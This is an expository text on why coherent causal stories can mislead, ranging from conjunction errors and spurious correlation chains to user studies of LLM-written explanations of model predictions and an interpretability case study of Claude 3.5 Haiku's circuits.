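A belief can also lose its support over time if people forget the better evidence and remember the worse. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people information about a product's reviews, some as a statistic about many reviews and some as a story, meaning a single review with descriptive detail. Participants estimated how favourable the reviews were, first immediately and again a day later.

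Over that day, the average effect of a statistic on people's estimates shrank by 73%, while the effect of a story shrank by only 32%. Suppose a statistic and a story each move someone's estimate by 10 percentage points. A day later, the statistic still moves it by 2.7 points and the story by 6.8. A single review is weaker evidence than a summary of many, so the weaker evidence now has relatively more influence on the person's beliefs, even though they have learned nothing new.

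Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to memory retrieval. A story's details resemble the later question about the product more distinctly, whereas people easily confuse one statistic with another. Their "stories" did not need a plot or a chain of causes, so the experiment shows that descriptive single cases outlast numbers, but not whether causal links add to this effect. It also measured the effect after only one day, whereas people may need to rely on an explanation months later.

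People can even keep relying on false information when a correction leaves an event unexplained. In 1994, Johnson and Seifert published experiments in which people read about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many readers noticed the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often if the correction also offered another cause, such as arson. Readers seem to prefer a discredited cause to none. A writer who retracts part of an explanation should therefore offer another possible cause, or at least state that the cause is unknown.

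### When readers are right to fill the gap

Readers have to supply causes to follow almost any text, as with Katie's bonfire. Strickland and Keil mention a classic finding about a similar story. People are quicker to confirm that water extinguishes fire after reading that Dorothy poured water *on* the bonfire than after reading that she poured it *next to* it, because in the first version they had already used that knowledge to connect the sentences.

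The causes that people supply are also often correct. In Strickland and Keil's films, viewers correctly inferred that the player had kicked the ball and were wrong only about having seen it. This mistake is usually harmless in ordinary life, but it is serious for a witness, who must separate what he saw from what he inferred. It is just as serious for anyone judging how well an explanation is supported, because an inference that feels like an observation no longer seems to need checking.

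*Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* gives narrative a larger role in understanding than Velleman does. Siegel, its author, starts from the view that one thing explains another if changing the first would predictably change the second. He denies that providing a model of this kind is enough to provide understanding, and he connects scientific understanding with narrative. On this view, a story can contribute something that a correct diagram lacks. This is compatible with Velleman's warning, since a story can make a diagram intelligible without being evidence that the diagram is correct.

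People can also rely less on stories when they judge evidence. In the 1992 experiments, those who gave one verdict at the end reasoned as the story model predicts, while those who gave a judgement after each block of evidence adjusted their opinion step by step. Hastie and Pennington also watched four trial judges work through two of the cases previously given to mock jurors. The judges built stories too, but they spent much more time on the credibility of witnesses and the strength of each inference. Four judges are too few to establish that training explains this difference, though it would be surprising if it had no effect.

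The more causes that could have produced an effect, the less people should trust the one they supplied. A ball that flies off just after a leg swings at it has almost certainly been kicked. Blood on a sock, as in the Simpson case, could come from a murder, a careless laboratory or a police officer who planted it. Jurors are supposed to lose confidence in a story when a second one also fits the evidence, but they can do so only if somebody thinks of the second story, and a fluent first story gives them little reason to look for one.

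## Why a chain of sound causal links can give a false whole

The natural way to check a causal story is to ask whether each event could have led to the next. Even if the answer is yes every time, the story can still be wrong about how its beginning relates to its end. Examples from probability, statistics and the philosophy of causation show how this can happen.

### Adding a cause

Suppose all the fish in a village pond die after a dry spring. A neighbour says the dry spring lowered the pond, the shallower water warmed up, the warmth made algae multiply, the algae used up the oxygen at night, and the lack of oxygen killed the fish. If each of these five links has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole story has a 59% chance of being right (0.9⁵). At 70% per link, the chance is 17%. To be 90% sure of the whole story, the neighbour would have to be about 98%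 sure of each link.

The reason is the conjunction rule. The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, because A happens whenever both do. So adding an event to a story can never make the story more probable.

Adding a causal link to a scenario can easily make it *seem* more probable, however. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a test with 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%. The forecasters thus rated a suspension together with an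 invasion as more than three times as probable as a suspension with or without one.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be *if* the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension of diplomatic relations 30% of the time. The probability of both is only 0.3%, but 30% comes to mind more easily.

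Another of their problems shows how much the causal link matters. They told students that a health survey had included a Mr. F., picked at random, and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the person over 55 was a different man, Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29%. The two facts were as probable as before, but Mr. G.'s age didn't help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

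Adding a motive can also make a story seem more likely while making it less probable. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above drug addiction, but 50% did when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The motives jurors guess at to complete a story also make it less probable, however convincing they are.

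Some of these errors may come from the wording of the question. People make far fewer of them when asked how many people fit each description instead of how probable each description is, so some may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". If so, they are better at probability than they look, but they are judging how good the story is.

The conjunction rule only applies when comparing a story with a part of itself, so a detailed story can still be more probable than a different, shorter one. The neighbour could more safely claim that the dry spring somehow killed the fish. That would still be true if the algae had done no harm and the fish had died because they ran out of room.

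### A correlation that isn't there

The next problem arises even when the analyst knows every link exactly. *Cheating with Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2020) examines how large a false correlation a model can produce when an analyst wants to show that two things are strongly correlated. The analyst uses real data and calculates correctly, but can choose which other variables go into the model.

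Suppose that pupils' marks in maths (X) and drawing (Y) at a school are uncorrelated, and that each has a variance of 1. Let M be a combined mark, (X + Y)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives M a variance of 1 too. M then has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both X and Y. Pupils who are good at maths tend to have a high combined mark, and pupils with a high combined mark tend to be good at drawing.

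Both statements are true. But an analyst who arranges the variables in a chain, X → M → Y, will multiply the two correlations and conclude that maths and drawing correlate at 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, when their true correlation is 0.

Multiplying is valid only if X gives no further information about Y once M is known. Here, X and M together determine Y exactly, because Y = √2M − X. Among pupils with the same combined mark, those who are better at maths are always worse at drawing. The second arrow also points the wrong way, since a good drawing mark raises the combined mark, not the reverse. Checking only the size of the two correlations would reveal neither problem.

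With one variable in the middle, 0.5 is the largest false correlation possible between two things that are really uncorrelated. More variables allow a larger one. To see why, picture each variable as an arrow, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Uncorrelated variables are at right angles, and M lies halfway between X and Y, at 45° to each. Two variables in the middle can divide the right angle into three steps of 30°. The cosine of 30° is 0.87, and 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.65. With *n* equal steps the chain implies a correlation of cos(90°/*n*) to the power *n*:

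| Links in the chain | Correlation at each link | Correlation the chain implies | True correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0 |

Eliaz and colleagues prove that, with a given number of variables, almost no model can imply a higher correlation than this, and that the implied correlation approaches 1 as the chain gets longer. For any other true correlation, the 90° becomes the angle whose cosine is that correlation. Two variables with a correlation of −1 are 180° apart, yet a chain of ten links could make their correlation look like +0.61.

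Adding links made the story about the pond less probable, but here it makes both the false conclusion and each individual link look stronger.

The proof describes a worst case. It assumes that the sample is so large that chance plays no part, and that the relationships are linear or the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. The model must also get the average and spread of each variable right, which even a lay audience could check. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the analyst can pick the middle variables from a large pool. Someone who chose them for good reasons before seeing the data would have to be very unlucky to get close to the limit.

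An analyst who searches real data for a misleading chain can get fairly close to the largest correlation such a chain could imply. In a World Health Organization database with hundreds of variables for the world's countries, urban population and deaths from liver cancer have a correlation of 0.05. When Eliaz and colleagues put coal consumption between them, the chain implied a correlation of 0.43. The most that any single middle variable could produce is about 0.53. The chain also has a plausible mechanism, in which cities burn coal and coal gives people cancer.

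They also worry about drug trials. A company may have to wait ten years to find out whether a drug helps patients survive, but it can quickly measure the drug's effect on a biomarker (such as a substance in the blood) that past data link to survival. If there are many such biomarkers, the company can pick the one that makes the drug look best.

### The boulder and the hiker

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argues that a causal chain can mislead even when every link is a genuine cause and not just a correlation. He uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker. The hiker sees it and ducks, the boulder flies overhead, and the hiker survives.

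The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive. Did the boulder cause the hiker to survive? Hitchcock writes the case as two rules. The hiker ducks if the boulder falls, and otherwise doesn't. The hiker survives if the boulder doesn't fall or if the hiker ducks. The rules give these outcomes:

| | Boulder falls | Hiker ducks | Hiker survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes |
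| The hiker fails to duck | yes | no | no |
| The boulder stays put | no | no | yes |

Each link passes the counterfactual test that researchers use to draw the causal network of a story. Without the boulder, the hiker would not have ducked, and if the hiker had not ducked, the boulder would have killed them. But without the boulder, the hiker would have survived anyway. The boulder both threatens the hiker's survival and prompts the hiker to duck, and these two effects cancel out.

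Nadia's clock has the same structure. Its stopping led her to remove the moth, which got it ticking again, but if it had never stopped, it would have been ticking anyway. Stories in which somebody fixes a problem often work like this, so the failure is more than a philosopher's curiosity. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern gives the example of hot weather raising a person's core temperature. The rise sets off the body's cooling system, which returns the temperature to normal, but nobody would say that the hot weather made it normal.

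A chain can also fail without any cancelling. In another of Hitchcock's cases, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite affected which hand he used, but the explosion depended only on whether he pressed the detonator.

Some philosophers still hold that if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. David Lewis defined causation in terms of chains, so for him the boulder did cause the hiker's survival, and he thought that people deny this because boulders *generally* kill hikers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the debate as hard to settle. But this dispute over the word "cause" matters little to someone reading an explanation, who usually wants to know whether removing the boulder would have changed whether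 the hiker survived, and both sides can agree that it would not have.

Halpern thinks people expect causes to carry along a chain because in everyday life they usually do, although he bases this mainly on introspection and on asking colleagues. He also proves that the inference is safe when each event in the chain happens only because something earlier disturbed a state of rest. For example, a billiards player hits ball A, which hits ball B, which hits ball C. If the player does nothing, ball A stays still, and if the player does nothing and ball A stays still, so does ball B. The shot therefore causes ball C to move. The hiker's case fails this condition because the hiker would survive if nothing happened.

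### Testing the first event against the last

For both the school marks and the boulder, the remedy is to skip the middle of the chain and test what the first event does to the last. The correlation between the maths and drawing marks is 0. Taking away the boulder leaves the hiker alive. The neighbour with the dead fish could keep one pond topped up through the next dry spring and leave a similar one alone. A path of several steps through an attribution graph can be tested in the same way.

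Changing the first event in the chain is a better test than measuring its correlation with the last event, because something else could be affecting both. If hot weather dries out ponds and also spreads a fish disease, low water and dead fish will occur together even if the low water is harmless.

A direct test can also miss a real cause. Hitchcock describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. If the trainee had not fired, the victim would still have died, even though the trainee's shot plainly caused the death. The solution is to prevent the supervisor from shooting before removing the trainee's shot. A test that finds no difference should therefore be repeated with any backup cause disabled.

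A direct test also doesn't show *how* the first event affects the last. If the topped-up pond keeps its fish, the neighbour has good evidence that the dry spring killed the others, but none that algae played a part.

### When coherence counts as evidence

Often nobody can run the direct test. A geologist can't remove an asteroid and see whether the dinosaurs survive. Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* nevertheless supports using narratives in history and in sciences that study the past. They admit that stories are seductive and that a causal chain is persuasive only if each link is. But they argue that a coherent story must do more than avoid contradicting itself.

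Their example is the return of life to the volcanic island of Krakatoa after the eruption of 1883. A coherent account can't have plant-eaters arriving before plants. The first species to arrive must have lived in the region, had a credible way of crossing the sea, and been able to survive the conditions that the island's chemistry indicates. Each requirement comes from a separate body of knowledge, and few stories meet them all.

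They also separate productive speculation from idle speculation. Speculation is productive if it helps researchers work out where to look for evidence that could favour one story over another. For example, one team built a computer simulation of a sauropod, a long-necked dinosaur, partly by guessing at its muscles. The simulation predicted how the animal walked, and fossil footprints matched the prediction. By contrast, the suggestion that sauropods changed how they regulated body heat as they grew up would explain several puzzles, but it has not yet led to further studies.

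A harder case is a set of 78 medieval chessmen, most of them walrus ivory, found on the Scottish island of Lewis. The writer Nancy Marie Brown argues that Margret the Adroit, an Icelandic carver named in a saga, made them. There is no direct evidence that she did. Currie and Sterelny consider the story far from certain but useful, because it gives researchers a reason to compare the ivory and the carving style with other work that may be hers.

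This defence is compatible with the conjunction rule. Adding an unchecked link to a story lowers its probability, but checking a link and finding it sound can raise the probability of the whole. The neighbour's story, at 70% per link, had a 17% chance of being right. If three separate findings turn up, such as algae in the mud and a low oxygen reading at dawn, and each is three times as likely if the story is true as if it is false, that chance rises to about 85%. This requires the findings to be independent. If all three come from the memory of one person who already believed in the algae, they may count as only one finding, in which case the chance rises only to 38%.

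Putting the parts into one story can expose an error that separate checks would miss, because the writer has to work out what happened first. Currie and Sterelny discuss an account of human cooperation by the economists Sam Bowles and Herb Gintis, who use a separate mathematical model for each ingredient. In their model of punishment, people punish freeloaders only when enough others are willing to join in, so they need to signal to one another and coordinate. If cooperation depended on controlling freeloaders, punishment had to come early. But the skills it required would probably have developed only among people who already cooperated a great deal.

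## User studies of story-like explanations of AI predictions

The causes in a story about a pond or a boulder are events, so a reader can ask whether each one could have led to the next. The most common explanations of AI predictions are lists of numbers, with no events. Most people find these lists hard to read, so researchers have begun to use language models to turn them into prose. The model can get a number wrong or add something that was not in the list.

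### Scores without a sequence

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, gives each input a score for how much it moved one prediction up or down. (Researchers in this field call inputs "features", but they mean facts such as an applicant's age, not patterns inside a neural network.)

Suppose a model gives the average loan applicant a 50% chance of repaying and Omar a 60% chance. Its estimate would be 70% based on his income alone and 45% based on his debts alone. If the calculation starts with his income, income adds 20 percentage points and debts then subtract 10. If it starts with his debts, they subtract 5 points and income then adds 15. SHAP averages each factor's effect across the two orders, so Omar's income scores +17.5 and his debts −7.5. These scores add up to the 10-point difference between Omar and the average applicant.

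With five inputs, SHAP averages over all 120 possible orders, so its scores can't show which input the model used first.

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, use the language model GPT-4o to turn such scores into text. They give GPT-4o the name, value and score of each important input, and a note on what the model being explained predicts. For one house, a living area of 2,090 square feet has a score of 16,382, and a second floor of 983 square feet has a score of 16,217. According to the resulting text, the living space increases the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor adds about $16,200. Zytek and colleagues call any explanation in natural language a narrative, but this one is hardly a story, since it adds only units and rounding to the scores.

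A small change of wording can alter what an explanation is about. One of the samples written for GPT-4o to imitate begins "This house is cheaper because it has less above ground living space". The score for living space concerns the model's estimate of the price, not the price itself. If the estimate is far too low, the score can still be correct while the sentence is false.

### One loan application told three ways

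The loan example by Cedro and Martens includes a list-like description as well as the scores and the narrative. The applicant is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car. The model predicts that she is a good credit risk, and these are the scores:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Loan of 3,632 euros | +0.13 |
| Aged 22 | −0.12 |
| Rents her home | −0.04 |
| Loan is for a car | −0.03 |
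| Female | −0.03 |

The description gives each score its own sentence, in order of size. It omits that a positive score here pushes the prediction towards *bad* credit risk, so readers could easily think that the size of the loan had helped her. The narrative makes the direction clear and correctly adds that the other four inputs outweigh the loan (−0.22 against +0.13). An extra sentence or two in the description would have made both improvements without a story.

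In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the loan, but this order of steps can't come from the SHAP scores, because SHAP averages over every order of the inputs. The model may not even have a fixed order. For their experiments, Cedro and Martens trained random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, and each tree can check the inputs in a different order.

Cedro and Martens recommend that a narrative identify "the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction. SHAP scores contain no such mechanisms, so a language model that follows this rule has to supply them from general knowledge. One narrative, for a very similar list of scores, ends with the guess that "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". In another, the applicant's age lowers the risk and renting raises it, although both scores are negative and so must push in the same direction.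 It then explains why the model tended towards high risk, when the model had predicted low risk.

### What shuffling the sentences measures

Cedro and Martens also propose ways to measure automatically how narrative an explanation is. One is to shuffle its sentences, which should disrupt a story more than a list. They measure the disruption by the change in perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each word from the words before it. Shuffling raised the perplexity of the credit narrative from 15.10 to 22.89 (52%) and that of the description from 4.65 to 6.49 (40%).

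The measure doesn't always separate the two forms. On data about criminal reoffending, shuffling increased perplexity by an average of 15% for texts from a fixed template, but only 13% for texts from a program designed to tell stories.

A large increase also shows only that sentence order matters, not that the model worked in that order. An invented sequence of steps could raise the score as much as a true one. On the credit data, the narrative that explained the wrong prediction came from the method with the highest average (27%).

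To show that older measures give high scores to empty text, Cedro and Martens wrote a paragraph that explains nothing, with sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands." The paragraph matched or beat the credit narrative on most of these measures, such as the share of verbs. But one of Cedro and Martens's own new measures has the same weakness. It divides the squared share of distinct word pairs by the logarithm of the perplexity, which gives 0.31 for both the empty paragraph (0.94² ÷ ln 17.37) and the credit narrative (0.92² ÷ ln 15.10).

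None of the new measures compares the text with the SHAP scores or tests readers. Cedro and Martens call for user studies to find out whether readers better understand texts that score higher on these measures.

### Stories against plots

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested story-like explanations on readers in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 the SHAP scores for a prediction and asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made it, in at most eight sentences, with a summary at the end. Sixty-eight people then took the role of a bank employee and did four tasks, once with a story and once with a plot of the SHAP scores.

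| Task | With story | With plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| Predict the effect of changing two inputs | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Choose the statement that matches the story or plot | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Decide whether to give the loan | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The 50-point gap in choosing a summary is much too large to be due to chance. However, GPT-4 was instructed to end every story with a summary, so people may have just looked for the option that resembled it. They could not do this with the plot, because it contained no sentences.

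Predicting the effect of a change is closer to a test of transfer. Stories helped here too, but the evidence is weaker. The *p*-value of .029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether stories did better, and a two-sided test would give about .058. The difference in matching statements was not significant (*p* = .24). Each question also concerned a different loan application, so the differences may be partly due to some applications being easier to explain.

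The main difficulty is that comparing stories with plots can't show whether the story form helped. Someone who can't read a SHAP plot might do just as well with a dull description, like the one by Cedro and Martens, as with a story. Wolfe and Mienko compared their story about Alex with two expository texts on the same facts. An experiment on AI explanations would need a similar comparison to separate the benefit of a story from the benefit of prose.

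In this survey, 72% of participants felt that the stories helped them understand a prediction faster. However, participants took about 11% longer to answer questions with a story than with a plot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### How little evidence a convincing story needs

In another survey, 66 people without training in data science found the stories convincing in 93% of cases. They saw an overview of the inputs but not the SHAP scores, so they could not check whether a story reported the scores correctly.

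Thirty-six data scientists, who saw the scores, found the stories convincing in 78% of cases. Only 39% felt the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% expected the stories to do so for a general audience. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that might not be correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

An example loan story from Martens and colleagues gets facts about the applicant wrong. He lives in his own house in the story, but their table lists his housing as rented. In the story he has also recently taken out a loan of 750 German marks, which seems to be the loan he was applying for. Both mistakes fit smoothly into the story, so people who saw only the story would have no reason to suspect them.

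Martens and colleagues also tried explaining mistakes by an image classifier, a program that names what is in a picture. It had labelled a lighthouse as a missile. When the researchers blurred a cloud in the picture, the label changed, so the cloud had contributed to the mistake. GPT-4's story was that the cloud might have looked like the trail of a missile launch. That is a good guess, but blurring the cloud didn't show why it affected the label.

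Eighty-two people wrote their own explanations of six mistakes made by an image classifier and compared them with GPT-4's. In 75% of cases, they found GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own. When GPT-4 had no information about which part of the picture mattered to the classifier, the figure was still 67%. Much of what made the stories convincing therefore did not depend on evidence about the classifier.

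### Better decisions or more trust

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people know when to ignore a model's prediction. Their 320 participants each judged 20 cases. Half of the participants predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether people in US census data earned more than a certain amount. For each case, all participants saw facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o.

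A quarter of the participants saw no explanation. The others saw GPT-4o's reasons in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive, or deliberately full of propaganda and logical fallacies. The paper's title again uses "narrative" broadly, since the neutral explanation of one census prediction is a numbered list. The explanations also were not based on SHAP scores. GPT-4o made the predictions and gave its own reasons for them, which may not be what produced the predictions.

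The explanations are good at making awkward facts fit the prediction. In one census case, GPT-4o predicted that a woman earned more than $108,000 a year, although she worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral version mentions that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The persuasive version suggests that her hourly wage could be high, and the propaganda version calls her short hours "a strategic choice". Like the accounts of O.J. Simpson's cheerfulness, these explanations reconcile a fact with a conclusion without showing that the fact supports it.

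Explanations made no significant difference to how often people judged correctly (*p* = .44). However, participants who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction (*p* = .03). The increase with persuasive explanations narrowly missed significance, and propaganda explanations had no clear effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

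Following the AI more often improves accuracy only if the AI is right in most of the added cases, because each one in which it is wrong loses a correct answer. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in following the AI came from cases in which it was wrong. This would explain why accuracy stayed the same, but the finding needs a separate test because they had not planned the analysis in advance.

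About 30% of people did better than the AI with no explanation and 31% with a neutral one, compared with 23% for persuasive explanations and 24% for propaganda, but these differences were not significant. The researchers also did not find that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. In Golke and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, storylines often made overestimation worse.

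These results fit what researchers have found with other kinds of explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which people given explanations based on inputs or rules often made no better decisions than people given the prediction alone. They also cite an exception, an experiment in which explanations improved decisions about picking mushrooms.

The results are also compatible with the better answers that Martens and colleagues found. A SHAP story describes why the model made a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. For example, a reader can understand that a loan applicant's age counted in her favour and still not know whether she will repay the loan.

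### Checking the text against the scores

A bank can't survey people about every explanation it sends out, but a program can compare each text with the scores. Zytek and colleagues use GPT-4o for this comparison as well. It agreed with human judgements of accuracy on 48 of 50 test texts.

Zytek and colleagues then used the checker to test texts that had to follow a particular style. With a simple instruction and no style samples, GPT-4o wrote texts that the checker rated 100% accurate, but many lacked the intended style. With five handwritten samples, the average style score rose from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4, but accuracy fell to 78%. Adding samples that the checker had already approved seemed to help. They report 95% accuracy for the best mixture of the two kinds of sample, although their results for each of the nine sets of texts average only about 80%.

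The checker caused some of this apparent loss. Some texts about computer files contained phrases like "the larger file size", which it may have marked as wrong because it had no information about typical file sizes. It also rejected a text about a mushroom that matched the scores. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was cautious because a mistake about poisonous mushrooms could be dangerous.

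*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) leaves less to the language model's judgement. The model only extracts the rank, direction of effect and value of each of the four most important inputs from the story. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table. In one story about a student, this method found a wrong figure for how often the student went out, a reversed effect of weekend drinking and two inputs in the wrong order of importance.

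He and Martens started with 100 narratives from the worst of four test runs, and about 30 had at least one error. They sent the list of errors to a language model for revision, and the best version of the system left only 3 faulty narratives. Surprisingly, detailed instructions on how to correct each error worked less well, leaving 8 or 9.

In some versions, another language model suggested ways to make the text flow better. These versions ranked the inputs less accurately on four of the five datasets. One likely reason is that the order in which a text mentions the inputs usually indicates their importance, so moving a sentence to improve the flow can change the ranking. Some of the suggestions did not conflict with accuracy, such as replacing "however" with "in addition" between two inputs that both lowered the student's chance of passing.

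This check catches only some of the errors in a story. It would find the mistake about the rented house only if housing were one of the four inputs. It also treats vague words like "many" as correct, and it can't assess the guess about responsible young renters because that guess isn't about the rank, direction or value of any input. He and Martens describe an earlier attempt by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues to measure the plausibility of such assumptions using perplexity, which did not work for assumptions inside full paragraphs.

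Gandee and Giabbanelli (2025), in *Faithful Narratives from Complex Conceptual Models*, examined what can happen when a language model has more freedom to choose its material. They used a map of the causes of suicide, based on the views of 15 experts, with 361 concepts and 946 links. A full description of the map runs to almost 10,000 words, and they compared two ways of producing a shorter text. In one, an algorithm reduced the map to 57 concepts and 103 links before a language model wrote the text. In the other, seven programs summarised the full description.

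The two approaches produced summaries that overlapped about equally with those written by experts, but some of the programs that wrote new sentences invented material. One summary quoted a doctor who does not exist, claiming that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended electroshock therapy to address suicide. Another mentioned a real foreign affairs commentator who had nothing to do with the map. Both came from language models much older and smaller than today's, and GPT-4 did better. Programs that only copied existing sentences were the most faithful but the least fluent.

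Simplifying the map first can also make the text misleading. Gandee and Giabbanelli point out that if the algorithm removes 25 of a concept's 27 links, the language model will write as if there had only been two. The text is then faithful to the smaller map but not to what the experts said. They did not test whether readers understood any of the summaries.

The checks on SHAP stories have a similar limit because He and Martens assume that the SHAP scores are faithful to the model. A text that passes their test could still misdescribe how the model works. Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026), in *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, propose deriving explanations directly from the parameters of a causal model, because they think language models often produce fluent but unfaithful rationalisations. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead tests a language model's explanations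 of its answers against the model's internal computation, which a comparison with a table of scores leaves out.

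## How written accounts of model circuits compare with their evidence

SHAP scores don't show the steps between a model's inputs and its prediction. To find those steps, researchers have to trace activity inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that the model linked Dallas to Austin through Texas, and that it chose the word "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it. Each of these findings fits in a sentence, but the evidence for them is more complicated.

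### From Dallas to Austin

When the researchers gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". Here is an invented account of how it got there, told as a story:

> The model read "Dallas" and thought of Texas. Then it remembered that it had to name a capital, so it answered "Austin".

And here as exposition:

> On this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which make the answer "Austin" more likely. The Dallas features also directly make "Austin" more likely. A separate group of features makes the names of capitals more likely. Some of the activity has no known meaning.

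The story is easier to follow, but it leaves out the direct route from Dallas to Austin and adds the word "then". In the researchers' graph, the features for the state and the features for naming a capital form two separate branches, and nothing in the experiments suggests that one had to come before the other.

The graph describes the model only indirectly. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates much of the original using 30 million features instead of neurons. Because the imitation is imperfect, they add *error nodes* on each prompt to make up the difference, and nobody can interpret these. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, but the method does not explain these patterns. In a related case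 about opposites in French, a crucial step seemed to work by changing attention, so the graph could not show it.

The researchers then removed features and links that contributed little and grouped the rest by hand under names such as "Texas". One feature in that group responds to text about law and government in Texas, a detail lost in the group's name. The simplified graph still has more than one route to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues report both the two-step path and the shortcut, and found parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated.

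A graph of a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed features in the original model:

| Part of the account | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas leads to Texas | Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| "Capital" leads to naming a capital | Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened, while "Texas" hardly changed |
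| The answer depends on naming a capital | Suppress "say a capital" | The model gave an answer that was not a capital |
| Texas leads to Austin | Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The last test, the swap, is the most informative because it changes only the middle step, using features the researchers had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. If the Texas features had not influenced the answer, the model should have kept answering "Austin". Suppressing "Dallas" blocks both routes at their start, so it can't show whether the model used the route through Texas.

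The swap doesn't show how much the route through Texas contributed to the original answer. A strong enough push towards California could outweigh the shortcut, however important the shortcut normally is. Also, when the researchers suppressed features, they set them to a negative multiple of their usual value rather than to zero.

Some of the changes inside the model are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers held activity at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that any effects before that layer match the graph's direct links. Effects after that layer can differ from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues warn that effects running through several steps of a graph may not exist in the original model, so a chain can be wrong even when each link looks sound. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They also named and grouped the features before measuring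 the interventions' effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

### A rabbit chosen in advance

The second case is a rhyming couplet. The researchers supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the character that separates the two lines. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

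In the short account, the model plans to end with "rabbit" and writes a line that leads there. The account is easy to follow because it gives the model a goal. That goal explains both the last word and the comparison that prepares for it, just as Nadia's wish to mend her clock explained what she did next. Readers also know from experience what it is like to choose a rhyme and work towards it.

The word "plan" can suggest more than the evidence supports. A person who plans a rhyme usually wants something, considers the options and chooses one. The experiments show only that certain features were active early and influenced later words.

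Researchers can also test the claim that a model has a goal. If "rabbit" shaped the whole line, removing it should change the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, without the comparison. They also tried replacing both candidate words with "green" at different positions in the text, but this affected the last word only at the newline.

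They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line they print from this experiment ends with "a timid hare", so the features for "rabbit" seem to stand for something broader than the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their replacement model may have lacked features for the other words, or the model they studied may not always plan. Someone who knows only the rabbit example could easily conclude that the model plans every rhyme.

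### Later tests of planning

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments, because the company has not published the model. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and adds that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples. Later studies have therefore looked for planning in models that anyone can download.

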